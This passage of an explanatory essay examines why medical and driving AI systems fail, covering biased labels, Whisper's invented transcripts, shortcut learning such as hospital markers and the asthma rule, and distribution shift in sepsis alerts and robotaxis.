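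Bernhardt and colleagues also offered a less troubling explanation, that different disease rates can produce different error rates when the same threshold is used for everyone, even if the labels are correct. In the Stanford collection, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, compared with 14% to 21% of younger women. If this is the cause, developers could adjust the thresholds or give some cases more weight in training, whereas wrong labels would require experts to re-examine the images. The original study therefore gives good evidence that the groups' measured error rates differed, but not of why.

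Newer models still perform unevenly across patient groups. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, which learns by matching X-rays with the text of their reports instead of from a fixed list of diagnoses. On 666 Stanford images, it detected several conditions about as well as radiologists, with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.94, but how often it missed cases varied more between groups than it did for the radiologists. Radiologists had labelled these test images directly, which partly answers the objection about labels from routine reports.

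In the same study, CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional classifier on images from the Boston hospital whose X-rays CheXzero had learned from, but generally larger gaps on images from elsewhere. CheXzero and the 2021 classifiers were research models, so these studies show a risk of missed illness but do not document harm to patients.

### Watson and patients who did not exist

IBM used the Watson name for two cancer projects that people often confuse. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on one of them, the Oncology Expert Advisor. According to Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, privacy laws prevented the use of patient records, so the system drew on medical guidelines and journal articles. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

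Raji and Dobbe illustrate the weakness of this approach with a cancer drug that regulators approved in 2018 based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The drug's approval cannot explain the failure in Houston, because the article they cite for that project's end dates from 2017, so the example fits IBM's other project better.

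IBM developed Watson for Oncology with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported, from internal IBM documents, that the system's training relied on hypothetical patients and that it had given unsafe recommendations. The best-known one came from a test case, in which the system recommended a drug that can cause bleeding for a patient who was already bleeding. Doctors also used the system for real patients, but STAT's report did not identify anyone harmed by its advice.

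Hypothetical patients have no outcomes, so when a specialist writes down which treatment they would choose, nobody can check whether the patient would have lived longer. A model trained on such cases learns the preferences of the doctors who wrote them, and it can't learn about complications that those doctors didn't think to include.

### Transcripts of things nobody said

Training data can also lack examples in which the right output is nothing at all. This seems to be part of the reason that Whisper, a speech recogniser OpenAI released in 2022, invents text. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran it twice, in April and May 2023, on 13,140 short recordings of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They looked for added words that differed between the two runs and confirmed by hand that Whisper had invented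 text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%.

About 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence, made-up relationships or false illnesses. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. The true rate of invented text was probably higher than 1.4%, because the method missed any invention that was the same in both runs.

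Whisper's transcripts contained invented text for 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of people without it. The researchers linked this to pauses, since 41% of the audio from people with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% for the others. But within each group, recordings with invented text had only a slightly larger share of audio without speech than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for people with aphasia), so pauses may explain only part of the difference.

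Tests on audio without speech give more direct evidence. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that whisper-large-v3, a widely used version, wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of background noise and for 97% of 600 music clips. He explains that Whisper generates text much as a language model does, and produces fluent phrases when the audio contains little information. Developers often train newer recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out invented text. The remaining training data include almost no clips whose correct transcript is empty, so the new models never learn to leave a transcript blank.

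Whisper improved after the first tests. In December 2023, Koenecke and colleagues found that only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. Five other companies' services produced none on the same recordings, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had chosen those recordings for Whisper's earlier failures. Whisper remained popular. In 2024, Fortune reported that Microsoft and Oracle offered it on their cloud platforms. According to Zolkepli, whisper-large-v3 alone had about 4.6 million downloads a month by September 2026.

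Doctors now use AI scribes, which record a consultation, transcribe it and draft a note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that a scribe can transcribe every word correctly but attribute a doctor's question to the patient. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products, all of which left something out. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger experiment in which reviewers checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

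Those averages may hide larger errors for some patients. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, most published evaluations have used English-speaking patients in straightforward appointments. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two vendors' products in simulated appointments where an interpreter made scripted mistakes. More than half of the mistakes reached the notes, and mistakes in interpreting the patient's Spanish reached them more often than mistakes in interpreting the clinician's English. A scribe that accurately records an interpreter would repeat some mistakes, so the overall rate doesn't measure only the software's own errors. The difference between the two languages is more worrying, because a doctor most needs the patient's words in the note.

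### Children, and events that stay rare

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images and found that the detectors missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. Differences by skin tone were smaller. Children may be rarer in the training images, but they also take up fewer pixels because they are shorter, so balanced data might not close the gap.

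These research detectors worked on single camera images. Robotaxis track people over time, and many also carry radar and lidar, which do not rely on colour. We can't tell from these results how often a robotaxi misses a child, but they are a reason to ask companies for their own detection rates by age and skin tone.

If a rare event happens once in every *M* miles, a fleet that drives *N* miles will record it about *N*/*M* times. Driving further increases the number of examples, but not their share of the data. Cruise estimated how often its San Francisco crash could recur, and at that rate a fleet would have to drive 1 billion to 10 billion miles to collect 100 examples. At two million miles a week, Waymo's pace in autumn 2025, that would take roughly 10 to 100 years.

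A fleet will still meet rare events often, because there are so many kinds. If there were 1,000 kinds of dangerous event, and each happened on average once in 100 million miles, a fleet driving two million miles a week would meet about 20 such events a week. But after a year, it would still never have met about a third of the kinds.

Simulation lets engineers choose how often an event appears. They can take one recorded near miss and vary the speeds, the lighting and the pedestrian's path to make thousands of versions, without putting anybody at risk. But they can only vary what they think to vary, and the simulated sensors may detect people too easily. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash, for example, assumed ideal sensors. And because engineers choose how often each event appears, they can't reliably estimate the real crash rate from a simulation unless they know how common each event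 is on real roads.

### When more data helps

Daneshjou and colleagues closed the gap between light and dark skin in two skin algorithms by training them further on the diverse Stanford images. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. Training methods meant to make DeepDerm fairer without new images had not reduced its gap, which suggests that it lacked examples. The biopsies also supplied reliable labels. However, the training and test images came from the same clinics, so the gap might reappear elsewhere.

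A few examples can be enough if the model already has useful features. Kunwor and colleagues gave each model ten labelled images for each category of unfamiliar skin disease. A model trained on a broad range of skin conditions reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41, compared with 0.19 for the model trained on cancer. A clinic that mostly treats eczema and infections might therefore gain more by choosing a different starting model than by adding images to one built for cancer.

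More data does not help when the labels are systematically wrong, as they were in the care programme that used cost as a measure of illness. Training a model on more X-rays with the same doctors' reports would only make it copy the doctors more closely.

Adding the right kind of data can still do harm if developers leave out other data that the model needs. One response to Whisper's invented text is to train it on noise and music with empty transcripts. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper trained this way, then trained his own versions on both sounds without speech and correctly transcribed recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching".

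| Version | Background-noise clips with invented words | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard whisper-large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| Malay version trained with non-speech audio | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version, trained on both | 2.4% | 82.7% |

The Malay version invented much less but also deleted real speech. Its specialisation in Malay probably caused some of that loss, since it became far worse at most other languages. A cleaner comparison used 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training included the spoken phrases. In 31 pairs, the model trained with the phrases invented fewer words on real audio without voices, and in 32 it recovered more of the spoken phrases. The phrases used in training were computer-generated, so artificial examples can help. However, the benchmark's spoken phrases were also synthetic, and the gain on human speech may be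 smaller.

Developers can also reduce invented text without collecting more recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted Whisper's internal signals while it was running. For whisper-large-v3, this cut the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 87% to 27%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. Developers need to test any method on both speech and non-speech clips, because a model that never writes anything would get a perfect score on the non-speech clips.

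## Models that learn a misleading cue

A model can have enough examples of every group, all correctly labelled, and still learn to rely on a misleading cue, or shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example, in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position instead of shape.

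This fault overlaps with unrepresentative data, because the network never saw a star at the top left, but the two need different checks. A developer can find a missing group by counting the examples in each group, but to find a shortcut, somebody first has to suspect that position matters. Collecting a million more images in the same way would not help, because the stars would still be in the same two corners.

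### Why training does not choose the right reason

At least three rules separate the stars from the moons in the training images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A test on similar images cannot show which rule a network uses. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source.

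Suppose an X-ray may show a true sign of disease, *S*, and an irrelevant marker, *C*. Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. At the training hospital, both always match the correct answer, *Y*. Consider a model that computes the score

*f* = *wS* + (1 − *w*)*C*

Because *S* = *C* = *Y*, the score equals *Y* for every *w* between 0 and 1, so all these values fit the training data equally well. At a new hospital that does not use the marker, *C* is always 0 and every ill patient scores *w*. With a threshold of 0.5, a model with *w* = 0.8 detects all of them, while a model with *w* = 0.2 detects none.

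D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in realistic systems. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and chance is unlikely to explain this (p = 0.007). In a similar experiment with ten skin-condition models, accuracy on one of the darker skin types also varied more than expected, though the researchers called that result exploratory. A developer who trains one copy and runs only the standard test could therefore get a good or a bad copy by luck, and might not know which.

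Sometimes a misleading cue carries information that the rest of the input lacks, so the most accurate model for the training data has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Removing the cue lowers the model's score on the standard test. When a shortcut comes from underspecification instead, developers may be able to steer training towards a better model without losing accuracy on that test.

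### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital, Mount Sinai in New York and an Indiana hospital network. They trained models on the NIH and Mount Sinai images, separately and together, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

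| Training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The combined model's AUC of 0.931 is misleading. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH's, so Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined collection, while the NIH supplied about 80% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, has an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. The researchers tried such a rule on their test images, and it scored 0.861. The rule can't distinguish between images from the same hospital. When tested on one hospital at a time, the combined model scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, about the same as the models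 trained on one hospital.

A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly from the small "left" and "right" markers that staff place on X-rays. This does not prove that the pneumonia model used that information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in each hospital's pneumonia rate. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital, the model's score rose on images from the training hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

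That experiment is good evidence that the model exploited differences between the hospitals. The size of the drop in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The combined model had the highest score in Indiana, so it may also have learned something useful about pneumonia from the pooled data.

### COVID-19 and the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the answer perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind from 408 positive images, collected from journal figures and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. When tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the models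 lost half their predictive performance. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

The researchers ruled out two other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the networks' complexity did not cause it. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it.

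To find the cues, the researchers first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the left and right markers. They also highlighted arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained another network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image's borders.

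Finally, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The models' predictions shifted towards the group in which each marker was common, and they shifted more than when random patches of the same size were swapped. This is the most convincing of the three tests because it changes the suspected cue without changing the lungs.

DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of disease. They studied reconstructions of research models, not products used in hospitals. But *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found few if any clinically usable COVID-19 imaging models, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

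Developers can look for some misleading cues before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to separate positive from negative X-rays using one irrelevant property at a time. In COVIDx, a popular public collection, sharpness and contrast were enough to tell the two groups apart. Three collections assembled by medical professionals lacked these two shortcuts, although they could contain others.

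### Ink around a mole

Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a commercial melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 moles and melanomas, drew on the skin with the violet ink that surgeons use, and photographed the same lesions again. They also cropped the marked images to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from the rates they reported.

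| Image | Melanomas flagged, of 23 | Benign moles flagged, of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

Since the lesions were the same each time, the ink almost certainly caused the 41 extra false alarms. Winkler and colleagues suspected that doctors had inked melanomas more often than harmless moles in the classifier's training images, but did not confirm this. If they were right, the failure is structural, because the ink reflects a doctor's judgement that may rest on information missing from the photograph.

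The classifier did better on cropped images than on uncropped images of unmarked skin, which suggests that other things around the lesion also misled it. The errors in this test would have caused unnecessary worry and biopsies. A classifier that relies on ink could also score an unmarked melanoma too low, but the study gives little evidence of this, because the classifier missed only one of the 23 melanomas without ink.

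### The asthma rule

The best-known medical example of a misleading cue comes from a model that was never used on patients. In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

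Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. These patients may also have sought help sooner, as Caruana (2017) noted in a talk. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model's inputs covered medical history, examinations, blood tests and X-rays, but not intensive care, so it linked the good outcomes to asthma. If a hospital had used the model's predictions to decide whom to admit, it might have sent home asthma patients who needed intensive care.

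Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of asthma patients would die at home and 5% die in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care, the records show 5% against 11%. The model correctly learns

P(death | asthma, usual care) = 5%

but the decision to admit depends on

P(death | asthma, sent home) = 20%

The case is also a specification error, because the model was trained to predict death under existing care, while the hospital needed to know what would happen without that care. Caruana (2022) has said that a model with the asthma pattern is a good model for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

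The researchers noticed the problem because they could read this model's rules. The project's doctors told them that the pattern was probably real and attributed it to prompt hospital care, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The most accurate model, a neural network, had presumably learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected it for asthma but had no way to know what other dangerous patterns it contained. They chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum whose weight on asthma they could change by hand. On one of the project's datasets, its AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for the neural network.

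### Flashing lights

Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot have repeatedly crashed into parked emergency vehicles. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) looked for a technical cause. They fitted emergency lights to an ordinary car, filmed it with several cameras, including one on a Tesla Model 3, and ran the videos through four widely used object detectors, which give each object a confidence score. With the lights off, the detectors recognised the car with scores above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores of at least three detectors repeatedly fell below 0.4. In one pair of frames, the score dropped from 0.98 to 0.03.

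In a test with another camera, the scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the rate at which the lights flashed. The effect was strongest in the dark. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame did not compensate for the lost detections.

The flashes change the car's colours in the image, and the detectors seem to have relied too much on those colours. Missing data may also explain part of the result, because the researchers found few night-time images of emergency lights in existing collections. Further training on images with artificial flashes raised one detector's average score from 0.63 to 0.80 but lowered another's from 0.49 to 0.40.

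The experiments show that emergency lights can disrupt common detectors, but not why any Tesla crashed. The researchers used only the camera from a Tesla and had no access to the company's detection software or to the crash recordings. A brief loss of detection also need not lead to a crash, since the car may brake when the detection score recovers. NHTSA told the researchers it knew of driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present", which supports the general concern but does not identify the cause of the crashes.

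### How well the defences work

Testing at another hospital exposed the pneumonia and COVID-19 shortcuts, but it can miss a cue that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that in images from new hospitals, networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model can use sex as a cue and still pass the test.

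Saliency maps show which part of an image a model relies on, but not which feature it uses there. For example, doctors often treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest drain, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) notes that a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Because both are in the same part of the image, a map that highlights that area could look reassuring even though the model misses untreated patients. Changing the image and checking whether the model's answer changes, as Winkler and DeGrave did, is more reliable, but the tester has to guess the cue first.

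Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model, which removes the need for that guess. It adds up a separate graph for each input, plus some for pairs of inputs, and experts can redraw any graph that looks wrong. Its AUC on the pneumonia data was 0.857, slightly better than every other method they compared. The model also learned the asthma pattern, and it linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, perhaps for the same reason.

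But the asthma rule was easy to spot because it contradicted what doctors know. A plausible but wrong pattern could pass unnoticed. The team's hospital readmission model used nearly 4,000 inputs, and few people would read all its graphs. The method also suits records better than images, since a graph for a single pixel would mean little to a doctor.

Developers can also train on data from several hospitals and favour relationships that hold in all of them. This fails when all the cases from each source have the same label, as in the COVID-19 collections, because removing everything that identifies the source would also remove everything that identifies the disease. Zech's experiment suggests a simpler remedy. Developers can balance the disease rates across hospitals so that recognising the hospital no longer helps the model, although balancing works only for cues that somebody has recorded.

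Artificial images can break a correlation that real data always contain. *RoentMod* describes a tool that adds signs of a chosen disease to a real X-ray and leaves the rest of the anatomy largely unchanged. Researchers used it and found that models treated signs of one disease as evidence for another, and that training on the edited images removed this shortcut.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* tries to find misleading cues that nobody has listed. The researchers extracted 120 visual features that separated X-rays with pneumothorax from those without, then asked a language model to rate how irrelevant each was to the disease, without telling it which images contained drains. This could save experts a lot of searching, but the language model can only flag a cue if it can identify what the feature represents.

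### Whether large pretrained models avoid shortcuts

Many newer medical systems adapt a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, to particular tasks. Evidence from pathology, where models examine microscope images of tissue, only partly supports the idea that this broader training reduces shortcuts.

De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested ten pathology foundation models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. The medical centre that prepared a slide could be predicted from the models' internal representations more accurately than the type of tissue or cancer could. Centres stain and scan slides differently, so models can pick up on the hospital, as in Zech's study. A later study by Kömen and colleagues covered 20 models and 34 centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that models trained on more data tended to be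 more robust in that study (a correlation of 0.69), but none was fully robust. Correcting for differences in staining and between centres did not eliminate the loss of accuracy at other centres.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can contain information about the hospital without using it. De Jong and colleagues, however, found evidence that models do use it, tracing mistakes in cancer classification to similarities with other images from the same centre. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that models whose representations depended more on biology lost less accuracy to shortcuts, so the choice of foundation model matters.

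Models that answer written questions about images can also use the wording of the question as a shortcut. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) reports that a model came top of a standard chest X-ray benchmark without receiving any images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft study of six leading models of the time, found that they often answered medical image questions correctly after the images were removed.

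Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested this more directly in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026). They used 2,548 yes-or-no questions, keeping each question the same but replacing the X-ray with another patient's. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to everything. A text-only model scored 55.3%, higher than two of the five models that received the images. The text-only model scored 91.8% on a subset where the correct answer was always "yes".

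Three of the five used the images. But when an X-ray was replaced with one that called for the opposite answer, they kept about half of the answers that had been correct for the original. Some of this is ordinary error, since a model that often misreads X-rays will often misread the replacements too. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI models scored 50% to 73%. These were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the strongest commercial models may do better. Buyers could run the same test on any product by swapping the images and counting how many answers change.

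## When conditions in use differ from conditions in training

Even a model that never learned a misleading cue can fail under distribution shift. For example, a sepsis model released in 2018 could not have been trained on records of COVID-19, however carefully its developers chose the data. How to fix such a failure depends on what has changed.

### Three forms of shift

Let *x* be what a system receives, such as a patient's record or a camera image, and *y* what it has to predict, such as sepsis or another vehicle's path. The frequency of each combination of the two has two equivalent forms:

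*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* | *y*)

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. A photograph of the retina taken in a dim room is darker than the training images, although the disease is no different. Fog, dust and low sun similarly change the images from a car's cameras. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.4 million cars, after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. Investigators examined, in part, whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor for its cameras and respond appropriately.

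In label shift, the frequency of outcomes, *p*(*y*), changes, but the way each outcome appears in the data, *p*(*x* | *y*), does not. For example, sepsis may be rarer on a new ward, but septic patients there have the usual symptoms. Similarly, a power cut makes dead traffic lights common, but they look the same as usual.

In concept shift, *p*(*y* | *x*) itself changes, so the correct answer for the same input changes. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, followed sepsis at five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. Among patients with sepsis associated with COVID-19, mortality fell from 33.4% in the first quarter to 14.9% in the last, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. A model trained on the first months would have greatly overestimated the later risk of death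 from COVID-19 sepsis. An example from driving is a truck being towed backwards, because the direction it faces no longer shows where it will go.

Real changes rarely take only one form. Vaccination probably caused some of the fall in COVID-19 deaths, so a model that used vaccination status as an input would have faced a partial change in its inputs, while a model without it would have faced only a change in the relation between inputs and deaths.

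### When an illness becomes rarer

Label shift has the simplest mathematics. If π is the share of patients who are ill, and specificity is the share of well patients who get no alert, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that one model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6% in hospitalisations of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The other rows in the table are hypothetical and keep the same sensitivity and specificity but vary the rate of sepsis.

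| Share with sepsis | True alerts per 10,000 patients | False alerts per 10,000 patients | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 620 | 1,116 | 36% |
| 3.3% | 205 | 1,199 | 15% |
| 1% | 62 | 1,228 | 5% |

A model can be corrected for pure label shift without retraining, by multiplying each patient's odds of illness by the new overall odds divided by the old. For example, a patient with a 20% risk where sepsis affects 3.3% of patients would have a risk of about 7% where it affects 1%.

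A change in conditions can also make a warning more reliable, by the same arithmetic. Suppose one traffic light in 10,000 has lost power, and a car's camera sees no lit lamp at one in 1,000 working lights, perhaps because a lorry is in the way. Only about one in eleven "no lit lamp" readings then comes from a dead light, so it makes sense for the car to ask a person. If a blackout cuts power to 30% of the lights, more than 99% of those readings are correct, and most of the questions are unnecessary.

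On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead light as an all-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that the blackout caused a surge of requests, which delayed the answers. The cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so they had a suitable rule. The delays came from a confirmation step that had worked when dead lights were rare.

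### Why the same sepsis model does better at some hospitals

In practice, sensitivity and specificity usually change when a model is used at a new site. Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated Epic's revised sepsis model at four health systems. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the lowest rate of sepsis, at 1.8% of the encounters analysed, compared with 4.1% at the University of Michigan. Yet the model's positive predictive value was 20% at MetroHealth and 13% at Michigan. If sensitivity and specificity had been the same at every site, it would have been lowest at MetroHealth. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases at each site, the model raised false alarms for 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis and 17% of Michigan's.

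This is probably because many of Michigan's patients without sepsis were seriously ill with something else. The model's AUC was 0.82 and 0.85 at the two sites that were each a single specialist referral centre, and 0.90 and 0.92 at the other two, which had less sepsis. AUC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, so patients with and without sepsis must have been harder to tell apart at the referral centres. The difference remained even though each site had already trained the model further on its own records.

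An earlier comparison of nine hospitals found the same pattern with the model in use between January 2020 and June 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, researchers examined more than 800,000 patient encounters and found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients, but the hospitals with the most sepsis have the most to gain from a good warning. With only nine hospitals, the comparison can't show which of the three factors mattered, because hospitals that treat a lot of cancer also tend to have sicker patients.

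Conditions can differ just as much between departments. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of the clinical variables studied at one hospital had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. In some departments, common blood tests for inflammation and kidney function did not distinguish septic patients from others. Part of the difference may be due to patient numbers, since associations are easier to detect in larger groups. Even so, lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine departments, and simple scores with fixed rules lost more accuracy between departments than machine learning models did.

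### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

The pandemic changed the mix of patients in many hospitals within a month. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the original Epic model's alerts in four health systems, with a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
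|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many relatively healthy patients, but this cannot account for the whole rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come from 14% of the remaining patients, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new or sicker patients.

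The researchers did not measure accuracy, so nobody can tell from these counts how many of the extra alerts were false. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, but even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis routines around bacterial infections. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

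Michigan's decision to pause the model was reasonable even if the model was still as accurate as before. Wards have a limited number of nurses, and the extra alerts came when they were already busy with a new disease. A later validation study also found that the model missed most sepsis cases at Michigan, which suggests that the hospital lost little by pausing it, though the study used hospitalisations from before the pandemic.

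### Eye screening in Thai clinics

When Google's model for detecting diabetic eye disease was used in Thailand, the disease was the same as in training but the photographs were different. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if doctors do not find the damage early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read a photograph. The model found signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in ten minutes.

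*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the system's use at 11 clinics, based on observation and interviews with nurses. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any photograph below a set standard. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

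At first, every patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Some nurses thought the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes and wasted time retaking or editing them. The system also had to upload each image, and a slow connection at one clinic limited staff to screening ten patients in two hours.

Rejecting a poor image is sensible because a guess might miss disease hidden by blur. But it caused problems in use because the designers had expected poor images to be rare. The researchers changed the procedure and did not need to change the model. Specialists began reviewing rejected photographs together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel, as Beede (2020) explained in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

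A larger study suggests that the model itself performed well. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covers 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Accuracy doesn't measure the journeys and queues that the nurses described, so both findings can be right.

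### When a model changes its own later data

A model that affects treatment can create a shift by itself. Suppose 100 patients have the same record *x*, and 40 of them would deteriorate without help. The model correctly predicts a 40% risk and raises an alert. Staff treat all the patients early, and only 10 deteriorate. The hospital's data now show

*p*(deterioration | *x*, alert) = 10%

but the decision to raise an alert depends on

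*p*(deterioration | *x*, no alert) = 40%

Anyone who checks the alerts will find that 90 of the 100 patients stayed well and may conclude that the model raises too many false alarms. If the developers retrain it on the new records, it will learn a risk of 10% for such patients. With a threshold of 20%, it will then stop raising alerts for them, and the share who deteriorate will return to 40%. The asthma rule arose in the same way, except that doctors gave the successful treatment on their own judgement.

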